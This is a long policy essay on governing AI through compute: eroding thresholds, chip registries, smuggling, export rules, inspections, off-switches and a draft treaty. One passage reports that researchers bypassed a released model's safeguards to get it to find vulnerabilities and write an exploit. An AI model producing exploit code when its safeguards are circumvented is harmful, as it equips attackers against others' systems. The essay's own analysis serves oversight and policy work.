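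Amodei's worry about rivals is serious, even though his company sells the product that a halt would stop. A halt in one country leaves the others free to continue, and an international halt works only if each side can see how the other is using its chips. A short pause is at least easier to undo than a permanent ban.

### How a compute threshold loses its force

Many of these rules need a size threshold, and most legislators have defined it by the number of operations used to train a model. Better algorithms weaken any such threshold. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train would take a third as many after one year and about 3.7 × 10²⁴ (10²⁶ / 3³) after three.

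The table also assumes that each H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40% of its peak. The last column starts from a hypothetical cost of $100 million and adds Astral Codex Ten's figure of a 30% yearly fall in the price of computation.

| Years later | Operations for the same ability | H100s needed for a 100-day run | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | $100 million |
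| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 | $23 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | $5.4 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | $1.3 million |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 360 | $0.3 million |

The model falls below California's threshold within the first year and the EU's soon after the end of the second. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into force, and by then a developer could match a model at the threshold with about a fifth of the compute.

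The assumed threefold gain a year is close to the best-known measurement. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. The plausible range was five to 14 months, which puts the three-year figure between about 7 × 10²³ and 1.7 × 10²⁵. The sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss during 2026 suggests that progress may have sped up since, but the fall reflects extra compute as well as better algorithms, so it can't be used to calculate a new rate.

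A legislature can let officials adjust the threshold. The European Commission may change its threshold and designate models that fall below it. California's technology department must recommend updates every year, but only the legislature can make them. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill with a threshold of 10²⁶, would leave any change to Congress, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let the regulator raise the threshold but not lower it.

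As compute gets cheaper, more ordinary companies will train models above 10²⁶, and a fixed threshold would eventually cover firms nowhere near the frontier. That is a reason to raise it. But a higher threshold would also exempt more models as capable as those that worried Congress, so no single threshold can both exempt small companies and cover every dangerous model.

Some bills therefore set thresholds in dollars. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to systems that cost over $100 million to train at American cloud prices and earned at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). But a limit on training cost erodes even faster than one on operations, because chips also get cheaper. On the table's assumptions, it erodes by a factor of nearly 80 in three years. A threshold based on company size is steadier.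 Anthropic's framework for a federal law would cover developers of very large models that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A size test would keep the main laboratories covered if the compute threshold fell over time, but it would miss a small newcomer.

### Public computing centres and guaranteed shares

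A government can also give people compute. Restrictions alone would leave the five large American companies with most of the world's chips, and licensing might strengthen their position.

The EU's plan is the largest of its kind. In July 2026 the Commission invited bids for seven AI "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 advanced chips each, backed by €10 billion of public money and, it hopes, €20 billion of private investment, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *EU lays out USD 11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). Companies would build and run the centres. The EU and national governments would buy computing time, according to Playtech's *Gigafabricile AI ale Europei* (2026), so a start-up's access will depend on how officials allocate that time. Bids for the larger centres closed on 3 December, and bids for the medium-sized ones are due by 4 February 2027.

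The funding is less certain than the €30 billion figure suggests. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that only about €1 billion was committed at the launch and that the chips would still be American. Eighteen of the 27 governments have pledged about €3 billion, a third of it from Germany, according to *Politico*, EuroZprávy.cz's Czech summary of Politico's reporting. The Netherlands declined because its budget had no room.

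Seven centres with 100,000 chips each would have the equivalent of 1.75 million H100s if each chip were as powerful as 2.5 H100s, about the level of Nvidia's B200. That is almost exactly what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. The centres will take up to 18 months to build after the Commission picks the winners early next year. If the world's compute keeps doubling every nine months, they will open with about 1% of the total, or a few per cent if they install faster chips. That would be valuable to European researchers and start-ups, but it would not make Europe a rival to the American laboratories.

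Smaller programmes already exist. The EU's network of 19 "AI Factories" offers supercomputer time and technical help to eligible companies and researchers. In 2024, the US National Science Foundation began a pilot that gives academics computing time, partly donated by technology companies. These programmes let people outside the large companies study and test AI models, although few of the allocations are large enough to train a frontier model.

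If access to chips depends on money, small countries get very little. Lithuania pledged €1 million to the gigafactories, a thirty-thousandth of the planned investment, and a proportional share of the chips would be about 23. A treaty could instead guarantee each member a share of the world's compute. One per cent of that compute at the end of 2025 was about 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a 10²⁶-operation training run in two weeks. A country with that share would also need over 250 megawatts of power and people who could use the chips. If the chips were in another country, that country's government could cut off access in a dispute.

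In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, middle powers that join the agreement receive shares of this kind. *AI 2040* predicts that under its plan about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute by 2035. Five companies, all American, already met that standard at the end of 2025.

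### The surveillance objection

Plan A in AI 2040 drew the complaint that chip rules lead to an "Orwellian dystopia". The plan would register chip factories, buyers and data centres, and inspect them all. Operators of data centres that train AI would have to prove that they run the code they claim to run, and either the American or the Chinese government could eventually halt the chips. A government could use these powers against a newspaper or a political opponent that relied on the same data centres.

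Alexander replies by comparing the plan with American rules on controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Drug factories and pharmacies register with the government and accept inspections, and pharmacies record every sale in a database that doctors can read. The rules annoy doctors and patients and sometimes contribute to shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14 and few people would call the result a police state. Alexander argues that AI chips should be easier to regulate because a few large companies make them. He guesses that regulation would raise chip prices by a few per cent, much less than they fall every year.

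The comparison with the medicine database works well for rules on ownership. A chip registry would in one respect be less intrusive, since it would mostly list companies, while the database names patients. The comparison works less well for rules on use. An inspector who checks what a data centre is running may come close to seeing trade secrets and private conversations, while a pharmacist only counts pills. Remote shutdown could also let one government disable chips in another country, whereas a foreign government cannot close an American pharmacy. The surveillance objection is therefore much stronger against monitoring and remote shutdown than against registration.

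Alexander also points out that banks already report suspicious customers and OpenAI staff review some alarming chats. Readers of Astral Codex Ten answered that those practices are bad too, which is fair, because existing surveillance doesn't justify more of it.

Alexander concedes three drawbacks. The chip industry would move from about the 50th percentile of American industries to the 95th in regulatory burden. His own guess, before he consulted a chip expert and Claude Fable, was a milder move from the 40th to the 75th. Buyers of consumer devices might have to pay a temporary tax. And the United States and China would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. To compensate, Plan A would require companies to publish their research, so that others with enough compute could build comparable models. Alexander worries that a less idealistic government would pass the ban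 and drop the publication rule. That may be the most serious of the dangers he raises, since it would concentrate power even without surveillance of individuals.

### Phones, laptops and home workstations

Plan A does not restrict today's phones and laptops. AI chips such as the H100 are so expensive that hardly anyone owns one by accident, and ordinary chips are poor substitutes because they have too little memory and exchange data too slowly. The largest training run spread across separate locations reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that run used AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers, which nobody could arrange in secret.

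Governments would act if production of consumer hardware were heading for about twice its current level, which at present growth rates would happen in the mid-2030s. They could then cap production with tradable permits, or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they couldn't be used to train AI. Alexander says people still wouldn't need a licence for a laptop, though laptops might cost more.

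But the 5–10% estimate is for today's algorithms. If their efficiency triples each year, then after three years matching a 2026 frontier model would take only 0.2–0.4% of today's devices. Slow connections would still make the project very difficult, but production volume alone is a poor trigger.

Readers raised the harder problem that graphics and AI both rely on large numbers of multiplications and additions, so it isn't clear how a chip could be redesigned to do one well and be incapable of the other. Manufacturers would also design products that fell just short of the legal definition, as Nvidia did in 2022 when it slowed the connections between its A100 chips and sold the result to China as the A800. Regulators might broaden the definition after each new design until it covered gaming computers.

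One reader would accept the rules only if they exempted anything that can run from an ordinary 120-volt American socket. Such a socket supplies up to about 1.8 kilowatts, enough to run one H100 and its share of a server, but not two. The exemption would protect nearly every home user today, but it would become riskier as chips did more computation per watt.

### If AGI is cheap to train

Chip rules are hardest to make work if AGI needs no large data centre. Suppose someone finds a way to train it with only 10²⁴ operations. Steady progress could be enough, because if training became three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in just over four years. About 290 H100s could complete the training in 100 days. They would cost $10 million to buy, or about $2 million to rent at $3 an hour each, and their servers would draw under 0.4 megawatts.

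Most of the rules would then fail:

- **Reporting:** the run is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's, and the site uses less than 1% of the power that would trigger an environmental report.
- **Identity checks:** the cloud company knows the customer's name, but the order looks like thousands of others.
- **Licences:** the regulator could lower the limit to 290 chips, but up to 20,000 organisations outside the five largest owners could hold that many.
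- **Export limits:** smugglers have already brought hundreds of thousands of chips into China, so 290 more would be easy.
- **A cap:** the developer needs only a tiny fraction of the permits.
- **A halt:** inspectors would have to find every small cluster in the world.

Plan A's publication rule could make matters worse. It spreads power safely only if compute is scarce, because only people with enough chips can use a published method. If 290 chips were enough, publishing the method would let anyone with a few million dollars build AGI.

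Owners of many chips would keep some advantages. They can run far more experiments, so they would probably be first to find a way to build AGI with little compute, and many efficiency improvements give their full benefit only in large training runs. They could also run far more copies of AGI. If each copy occupied 25 chips, the small group could run about 11 copies, while OpenAI could run about 70,000 with the compute it used at the end of 2025. Rules on large clusters would therefore still affect who could replace millions of workers or run a huge research programme, even if they could not determine who had AGI.

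A small group with 11 copies could still do serious harm, for instance by designing a pathogen or attacking a power grid. Tom's Hardware's *AI researchers discuss risks and potential regulations* notes that the 2024 paper that made the case for governing AI through compute acknowledges that models needing little compute require other policies. Governments could make companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders, repair weak computer systems before attackers find them, and keep the most dangerous research methods secret. These measures take time, so a government that relies on chip rules today should start all three before it knows how much compute AGI will need.

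## Finding the chips and knowing who holds them

Licences, export limits and caps on chips all depend on knowing where the chips are, and no government is known to have a complete list. A chip registry would provide one. Marsh describes it as a database of the location and owner of every AI chip above a certain speed.

### What goes into a registry

The drafters would first have to decide which chips count. American export law measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is close to 16,000.

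Speed alone doesn't separate AI chips from consumer ones. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, has a TPP of about 5,300, while the A100, an AI chip from 2020, has about 5,000. The A100 still matters. Servers containing it have tripled in price and can cost up to $82,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Export officials therefore also consider whether a chip's maker designed or marketed it for data centres, and a registry could use the same test.

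*Compute governance 1*, a set of recommendations to the US Commerce Department, proposes registering chips at manufacture and reporting each later transfer. Each entry would need at least the chip's serial number, model, owner and building. Owners should also report chips that break or are scrapped, because otherwise those chips will appear to be missing.

### Checking the records against one another

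Some owners will lie or make mistakes, so officials need evidence from other sources. Factory records are the best starting point. TSMC knows how many processors it finished, and the memory companies know how much high-bandwidth memory they shipped to go with them. If the factories finished more chips than buyers registered, the difference is how many chips officials still have to find.

Sales figures are a rougher check. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's output from its revenue, prices and comments to investors. Nvidia's revenue from computing hardware was $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. That is 3.4 million chips at an assumed average price of $30,000, or 4.1 million at $25,000. A great deal of smuggling could go undetected within that difference of 700,000 chips, so a registry needs the factories' own counts.

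Customs data can show which route to investigate. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). If an eight-chip server cost $300,000, the gap would represent about 85,000 chips. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, because countries can classify the same goods differently. Other public records can narrow the search. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) combined trade data with Chinese government and company records and found universities among the likely buyers of restricted chips.

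Power use and satellite images help to find data centres. Marsh would have American intelligence agencies start with these methods abroad, since large data centres are conspicuous and run hot. An image can be compared with what the owner reports, though it can't show which chips are inside. A site with 10,000 H100s should draw about 14 megawatts at full load. If it draws only five, most of the chips are idle or somewhere else. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

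### The legal powers that could start one

The US government could begin finding the chips without a new law. Section 705 of the Korean War-era Defense Production Act lets the president demand information from companies for national defence. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains that Congress has since widened "national defense" to include energy production and critical infrastructure. Marsh thinks section 705 would probably be enough to count the chips inside the United States.

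The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, set a precedent in September 2024 when it proposed a rule under section 705, announced in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). The rule would have required leading AI developers and cloud companies to report to the government, but its threshold for a cluster was 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s, which is far too high for a registry. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, and BIS never finalised it. Section 705 expires unless Congress keeps renewing it, so a permanent registry would be safer with its own statute.

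For chips abroad, BIS can use the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. BIS can issue rules under the act without first asking for public comment.

### What the export rules already require

The January 2026 export rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), applies to chips sold to China and Macau. BIS used to refuse licences by default, but it now considers each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but its newer Blackwell chips are too fast.

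The seller must show that the buyer will screen its own customers, and must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Before export, an independent American laboratory tests a sample of each batch to confirm that the chips perform as the seller described. Sales of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of its sales in the United States.

A registry could use all of this information, but a laboratory test before export can't show where a chip goes afterwards. The procedure has also been little used, because none of the approved chips had shipped by May.

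A second rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and covers data centres anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP, the computing power of about 750 H100s, to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The exporter must obtain details of the data centre's customer checks. If the data centre won't provide them, BIS will presume the exporter knew that the data centre would provide that much computing power to such companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

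The November rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. This would give BIS part of a registry for the five countries, but officials would still have to check the reports.

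### Making chips report their location

The Chip Security Act would go further by directing the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. A House committee passed the bill in March 2026, and by November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill. On 3 December the last senator whose approval it needed agreed to keep it in the final text, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Act is not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

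The bill leaves the method open. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one option, which uses trusted servers at known locations. A server sends a signal to the chip, the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, a round trip of at least 25 milliseconds, so a chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds can't be in Shenzhen.

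Hoefer (2025) argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that tracking isn't feasible at scale, that smugglers could disguise a chip's location by routing signals through other computers, and that the tracking system would attract hackers. Rerouting works less well against a test based on delay, because a detour makes the reply slower. The feasibility objection is also much weaker now. An industry group that includes Nvidia once called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but on 30 November Nvidia said it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can report where their Nvidia chips are.

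Hoefer's best point is that a chip's location reveals little about how it is used. A chip in Singapore could be serving an American bank or training a model for a company in China. Officials would have to combine location reports with checks on customers and workloads. A chip that goes offline also stops reporting, so officials would know that something is wrong but not where the chip is.

### How many chips have reached China

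Much of the evidence for the smuggling estimates comes from detected cases. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the middle estimate, 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and found evidence of nearly 300,000 in indictments and investigative reporting. The rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling, so the lower part of the range is much better supported than the upper part.

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has a higher estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware in China by November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to 1.5 to 2.1 million chips, assuming the figure covers only the chips' own power. If it also covers servers and cooling, each H100 or H200 accounts for about 1.4 kilowatts and the total is about 1.1 million chips, within Epoch AI's range. SemiAnalysis hasn't published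 a number of chips, so its estimate may be much closer to Epoch AI's than it seems.

Nvidia calls smuggling a "nonfactor" and says recent court cases involved less than 0.5% of its controlled products. But court cases don't include undetected smuggling. The 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents that Epoch AI found evidence of would be about 1.5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but roughly a quarter of what China acquired legally or made itself.

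Besides smuggling, another way around the rules is to rent chips in other countries. Smuggled and rented chips together probably provide almost half of China's AI compute, according to *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). A registry that recorded owners but not large renters would miss much of this compute.

### What courts have established

In October 2026 Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor linked to the American server maker Super Micro, pleaded guilty to four counts: conspiring to violate export controls, conspiring to smuggle goods, conspiring to defraud the United States, and obstructing justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*).

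The scale of the scheme remains an allegation. Prosecutors say a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million of them went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. They also say that Sun helped set up thousands of non-working servers to deceive a Commerce Department inspector. Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, whom police arrested in March, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, who is a fugitive, also face charges. Both are presumed innocent, as The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* notes, and Super Micro itself is not a defendant.

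If the account of the inspection is right, the inspector could have caught the deception by switching on some servers at random and having the chips identify themselves. If a tenth of the servers in a warehouse were fake, testing 10 would give about a 65% chance of finding at least one fake, and testing 30 about a 96% chance.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware and rented much of it to the Chinese company Alibaba. American officials suspect that it also smuggled chips into China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no court has found anything against it. The Justice Department is running a criminal investigation but hasn't charged the company, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. On 23 November BIS put Megaspeed and six other firms on the Entity List, a trade blacklist; companies on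 it need a licence to buy American technology. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the firms were or would become involved in diverting chips, which is a much lower standard than proof in court.

Even the legality of the rentals is uncertain. BIS now says its older rules already required a licence to supply a data centre used mainly by a Chinese company, but Morrison Foerster calls such claims contestable.

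### Whether BIS can enforce the rules

The Megaspeed investigation began in 2024, and BIS asked for the company's sales records in May 2025, as Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List about 18 months after that request, and only after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive had put the company in the news. BIS had not added anyone to the list since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

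Enforcement is weak partly because BIS has little money. It had about $191 million in the 2024 fiscal year to police every kind of sensitive export, from chips to chemicals. The servers in the Super Micro indictment cost 13 times as much. Transformer describes the agency's resources as "extremely constrained".

Some of the delays seem to have been political or administrative, so more money wouldn't solve everything. According to a New York Times account cited by Lau and colleagues, Commerce agents spent months on the Megaspeed case until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The Treasury and the National Security Council, not BIS, wrote the agency's November rule, according to BIS (2026). With a registry, a small agency would know where to look, but someone would still have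 to visit the warehouses and act on the results.

### An example with 150,000 missing chips

Suppose factories make 5 million chips in a year, each as powerful as an H100, and officials trace 4.85 million of them. The other 150,000, or 3%, are missing. If each used about 1.4 kilowatts, including servers and cooling, together they would draw 210 megawatts.

The world's largest AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceX. Its target is 1.2 million Blackwell chips, or about 3 million H100-equivalents if each Blackwell chip counts as 2.5. The missing chips would have 5% of that capacity, so whoever held them couldn't match a leading American company, but would have about two-thirds as many chips as the first Colossus. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, according to Epoch AI.

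The gap matters more for a rule on training. If each of the 150,000 missing chips performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 19 days. California's law starts to apply at that size, so a secret project with those chips could train a model big enough to be regulated, even though it would fall far behind in running copies of the model.

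Some of the missing 150,000 chips would probably have an innocent explanation. If 2% of all chips were broken, in transit or waiting for paperwork, that would account for 100,000 of them. The remaining 50,000 could still finish the same run in about two months. Satellites might well spot them in one large building, but would have much more trouble if they were spread among many ordinary ones.

### Why delay makes counting harder

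A registry can record new chips as they leave the factory, but officials have to trace every older chip through past sales. Some of those chips can no longer be traced. Grunewald told Transformer that smuggled chips usually pass through a shell company or distributor in a third country, and that the shell companies then disappear.

The stock of older chips is also growing fast. If the world's total compute doubles every nine months from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and officials fail to trace 3% of whatever companies sold before the registry opened, the gap grows as follows:

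| Registry opens at the end of | Compute already sold (H100-equivalents) | Untraced |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 million | 0.6 million |
| 2026 | 50 million | 1.5 million |
| 2027 | 127 million | 3.8 million |

The untraced share might also rise, because China is making more of its own chips and American officials can't demand Huawei's factory records. Old chips eventually wear out or become too slow to be worth the electricity, but the prices of five-year-old A100 servers suggest this takes a long time.

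## Checking what the chips are used for and acting on violations

To enforce a rule on how AI chips are used, a government needs a way to check what known chips are doing and a planned response to violations. A registry doesn't show whether the chips it lists are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a model above a legal limit.

### Ways to check use

The easiest evidence to get is in cloud companies' billing records, which show how many chips each customer rented and for how long. These figures give the maximum computation the customer could have done. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days gets about 10²⁴ useful operations, too few to train a model above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Renting 30,000 for the same period provides about 3 × 10²⁵, which is enough, but the bill would be the same if the customer had run a finished model for millions of users instead. Billing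 records are also little help with Google or Meta, which own their chips and would be reporting on themselves.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set out the most detailed inspection scheme in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It includes resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, meters for power, heat and network traffic, and a declaration of every job the chips perform. Inspectors could then re-run some of the declared jobs and compare the results. If an operator declared 1,000 equal blocks of work and 50 were false, re-running 60 blocks chosen at random would expose at least one false block about 96% of the time, using 6% of the original computation.

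Inspectors and cameras are already routine in other industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras around the world. Both methods could therefore be used to monitor AI chips soon, but the techniques specific to AI are much less mature.

A government could also have data centres refitted to run models but not train large ones. Training uses thousands of chips that work on one model and constantly exchange updates to its parameters. When a model is only being run, a few dozen chips can hold a whole copy of it and send out little more than text. The refit would slow the connections between groups of chips, which would severely hamper training but barely affect running models.

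For a model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, one full exchange of corrections is 2 terabytes. Sending that takes 5 seconds at 3,200 gigabits a second, a typical speed for an eight-chip H100 server, but nearly 11 minutes at 25 gigabits a second. Over a training run with 50,000 exchanges, communication would take about three days on the fast connection and just over a year on the slow one. The slow connection could still carry hundreds of thousands of chatbot replies a second.

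Real training systems use their connections more efficiently than this, and Scher and colleagues claim the bandwidth difference only for 2025 algorithms. Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from inference, because the model spends much of its training producing trial answers, which is inference. As of 2026, the refits are still a proposal, and no law requires them.

They would also leave existing models running. Checking that nobody is training a new model is much easier than checking that nobody is using an old one to design a weapon or a more powerful successor. AI companies already scan conversations for some dangerous requests, but it is unclear how much they miss.

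An off-switch built into a chip would let someone disable it remotely. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a version able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop, while weaker versions might take months. They knew of no significant progress by late 2025. They think engineers could refit existing chips in one to two years if officials already knew where the chips were. Current chips probably have security flaws that would let their owners bypass remote controls, so the draft treaty relies on inspectors for now. If inspectors can't tell what a data centre is doing, its operator must turn the chips off.

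### From fines to shutdown

A fine is the mildest penalty and the easiest to reverse, since a government can refund it. The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's limit is $1 million per violation. At the revenue rate Anthropic reached in April 2026, the EU could fine it up to about $900 million. California's maximum for one violation would equal less than 20 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at that rate.

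Even the EU's fine might not deter a company with a lot to gain. If a forbidden training run is worth $2 billion and regulators catch one violator in five, the fine has to exceed $10 billion before a company would expect to lose money on the run. The company would also still have the model after paying the fine.

Taking away a company's licence can stop it from training or selling, but only where the law requires a licence. The MONITOR Act would create a licence for releasing advanced models in the United States.

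A government can also cut off the supply of new chips, as BIS did to Megaspeed by putting it on the Entity List. This penalty works slowly because a company keeps the chips it already has. If its rivals double their compute every nine months, a company that started level with them will have about 40% as much after a year.

Shutdown is the fastest response to a violation. A cloud company can disconnect a customer without any special chip, and a developer can stop serving its own model within hours. But customers who did nothing wrong lose the model too, and a shutdown doesn't stop copies of an open-weight model from running on other people's computers. Shutdown therefore makes most sense when waiting for an inspection could allow serious harm.

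### The order against Anthropic

The only real case of a government withdrawing frontier models began on 12 June 2026. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity partners. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, bypassed some of these safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited the vulnerability.

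The Commerce Department then ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Associated Press's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the most significant American step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

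The two sides disagree about how dangerous the flaw was. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's senior AI adviser, said the flaw made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested could write the same exploit, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

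Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion, but outsiders with access to the Amazon report could repeat the test. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders also made a similar point in an open letter. The government published no evidence of a specific threat. The order may well have been a false alarm, though nobody outside the dispute can be sure.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It also promised the government early access to important new models and quick reports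 of misuse.

### Licensing without a licensing law

The Commerce Department acted through an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without public notice. It has often sent such letters about chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this one unprecedented in its breadth, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

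The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. This second ground might justify blocking users in Russia, but it is an odd reason to block ordinary users in Canada.

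Both grounds also hold only if using a model over the internet counts as an export. BIS had taken roughly the opposite position on cloud software in three opinions published since 2009. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Before the two grounds were known, Rozenshtein had considered the government's authority plausible, at least for model weights and some dangerous outputs.

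Critics say the government now licenses models without a licensing law. The president's executive order of 2 June described a voluntary framework for reviewing models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. A later Just Security article argues that the president could not have imposed such a requirement without authority from an existing or new statute. Yet on 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

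*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI could hardly refuse after seeing what happened to Anthropic. On the right, the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) also calls the result a licensing system in disguise, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same view in June. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, as Conner notes in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

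The criticism seems right about the effect. A company that waits for a government's approval before a launch effectively needs a licence, and without published criteria it can't tell how to get one or appeal a refusal. But this doesn't mean governments should have no such power, and most of the dispute is about the lack of rules. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive had called for a power to block unsafe models.

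### A treaty with inspectors

No authority can enforce rules on the United States or China the way a government can fine or shut down a company on its own territory. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, propose that the two countries lead a treaty and police each other. They estimate that if the United States paused without such a treaty, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

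The draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector on site. Within 120 days, each member must move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. The treaty also bans research that would make AI training much more efficient. Violators face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and then unspecified measures to disrupt their projects.

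The plan depends on finding secret sites. According to the draft's commentary, intelligence agencies can probably locate a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but it is unclear whether they could locate one with 1,000. A site with 1,000 H100s could reach the treaty's limit in 29 days. But the limit has a wide safety margin, and the same site would need almost eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A small hidden site is therefore dangerous mainly if algorithms keep improving, which is why the treaty also restricts research.

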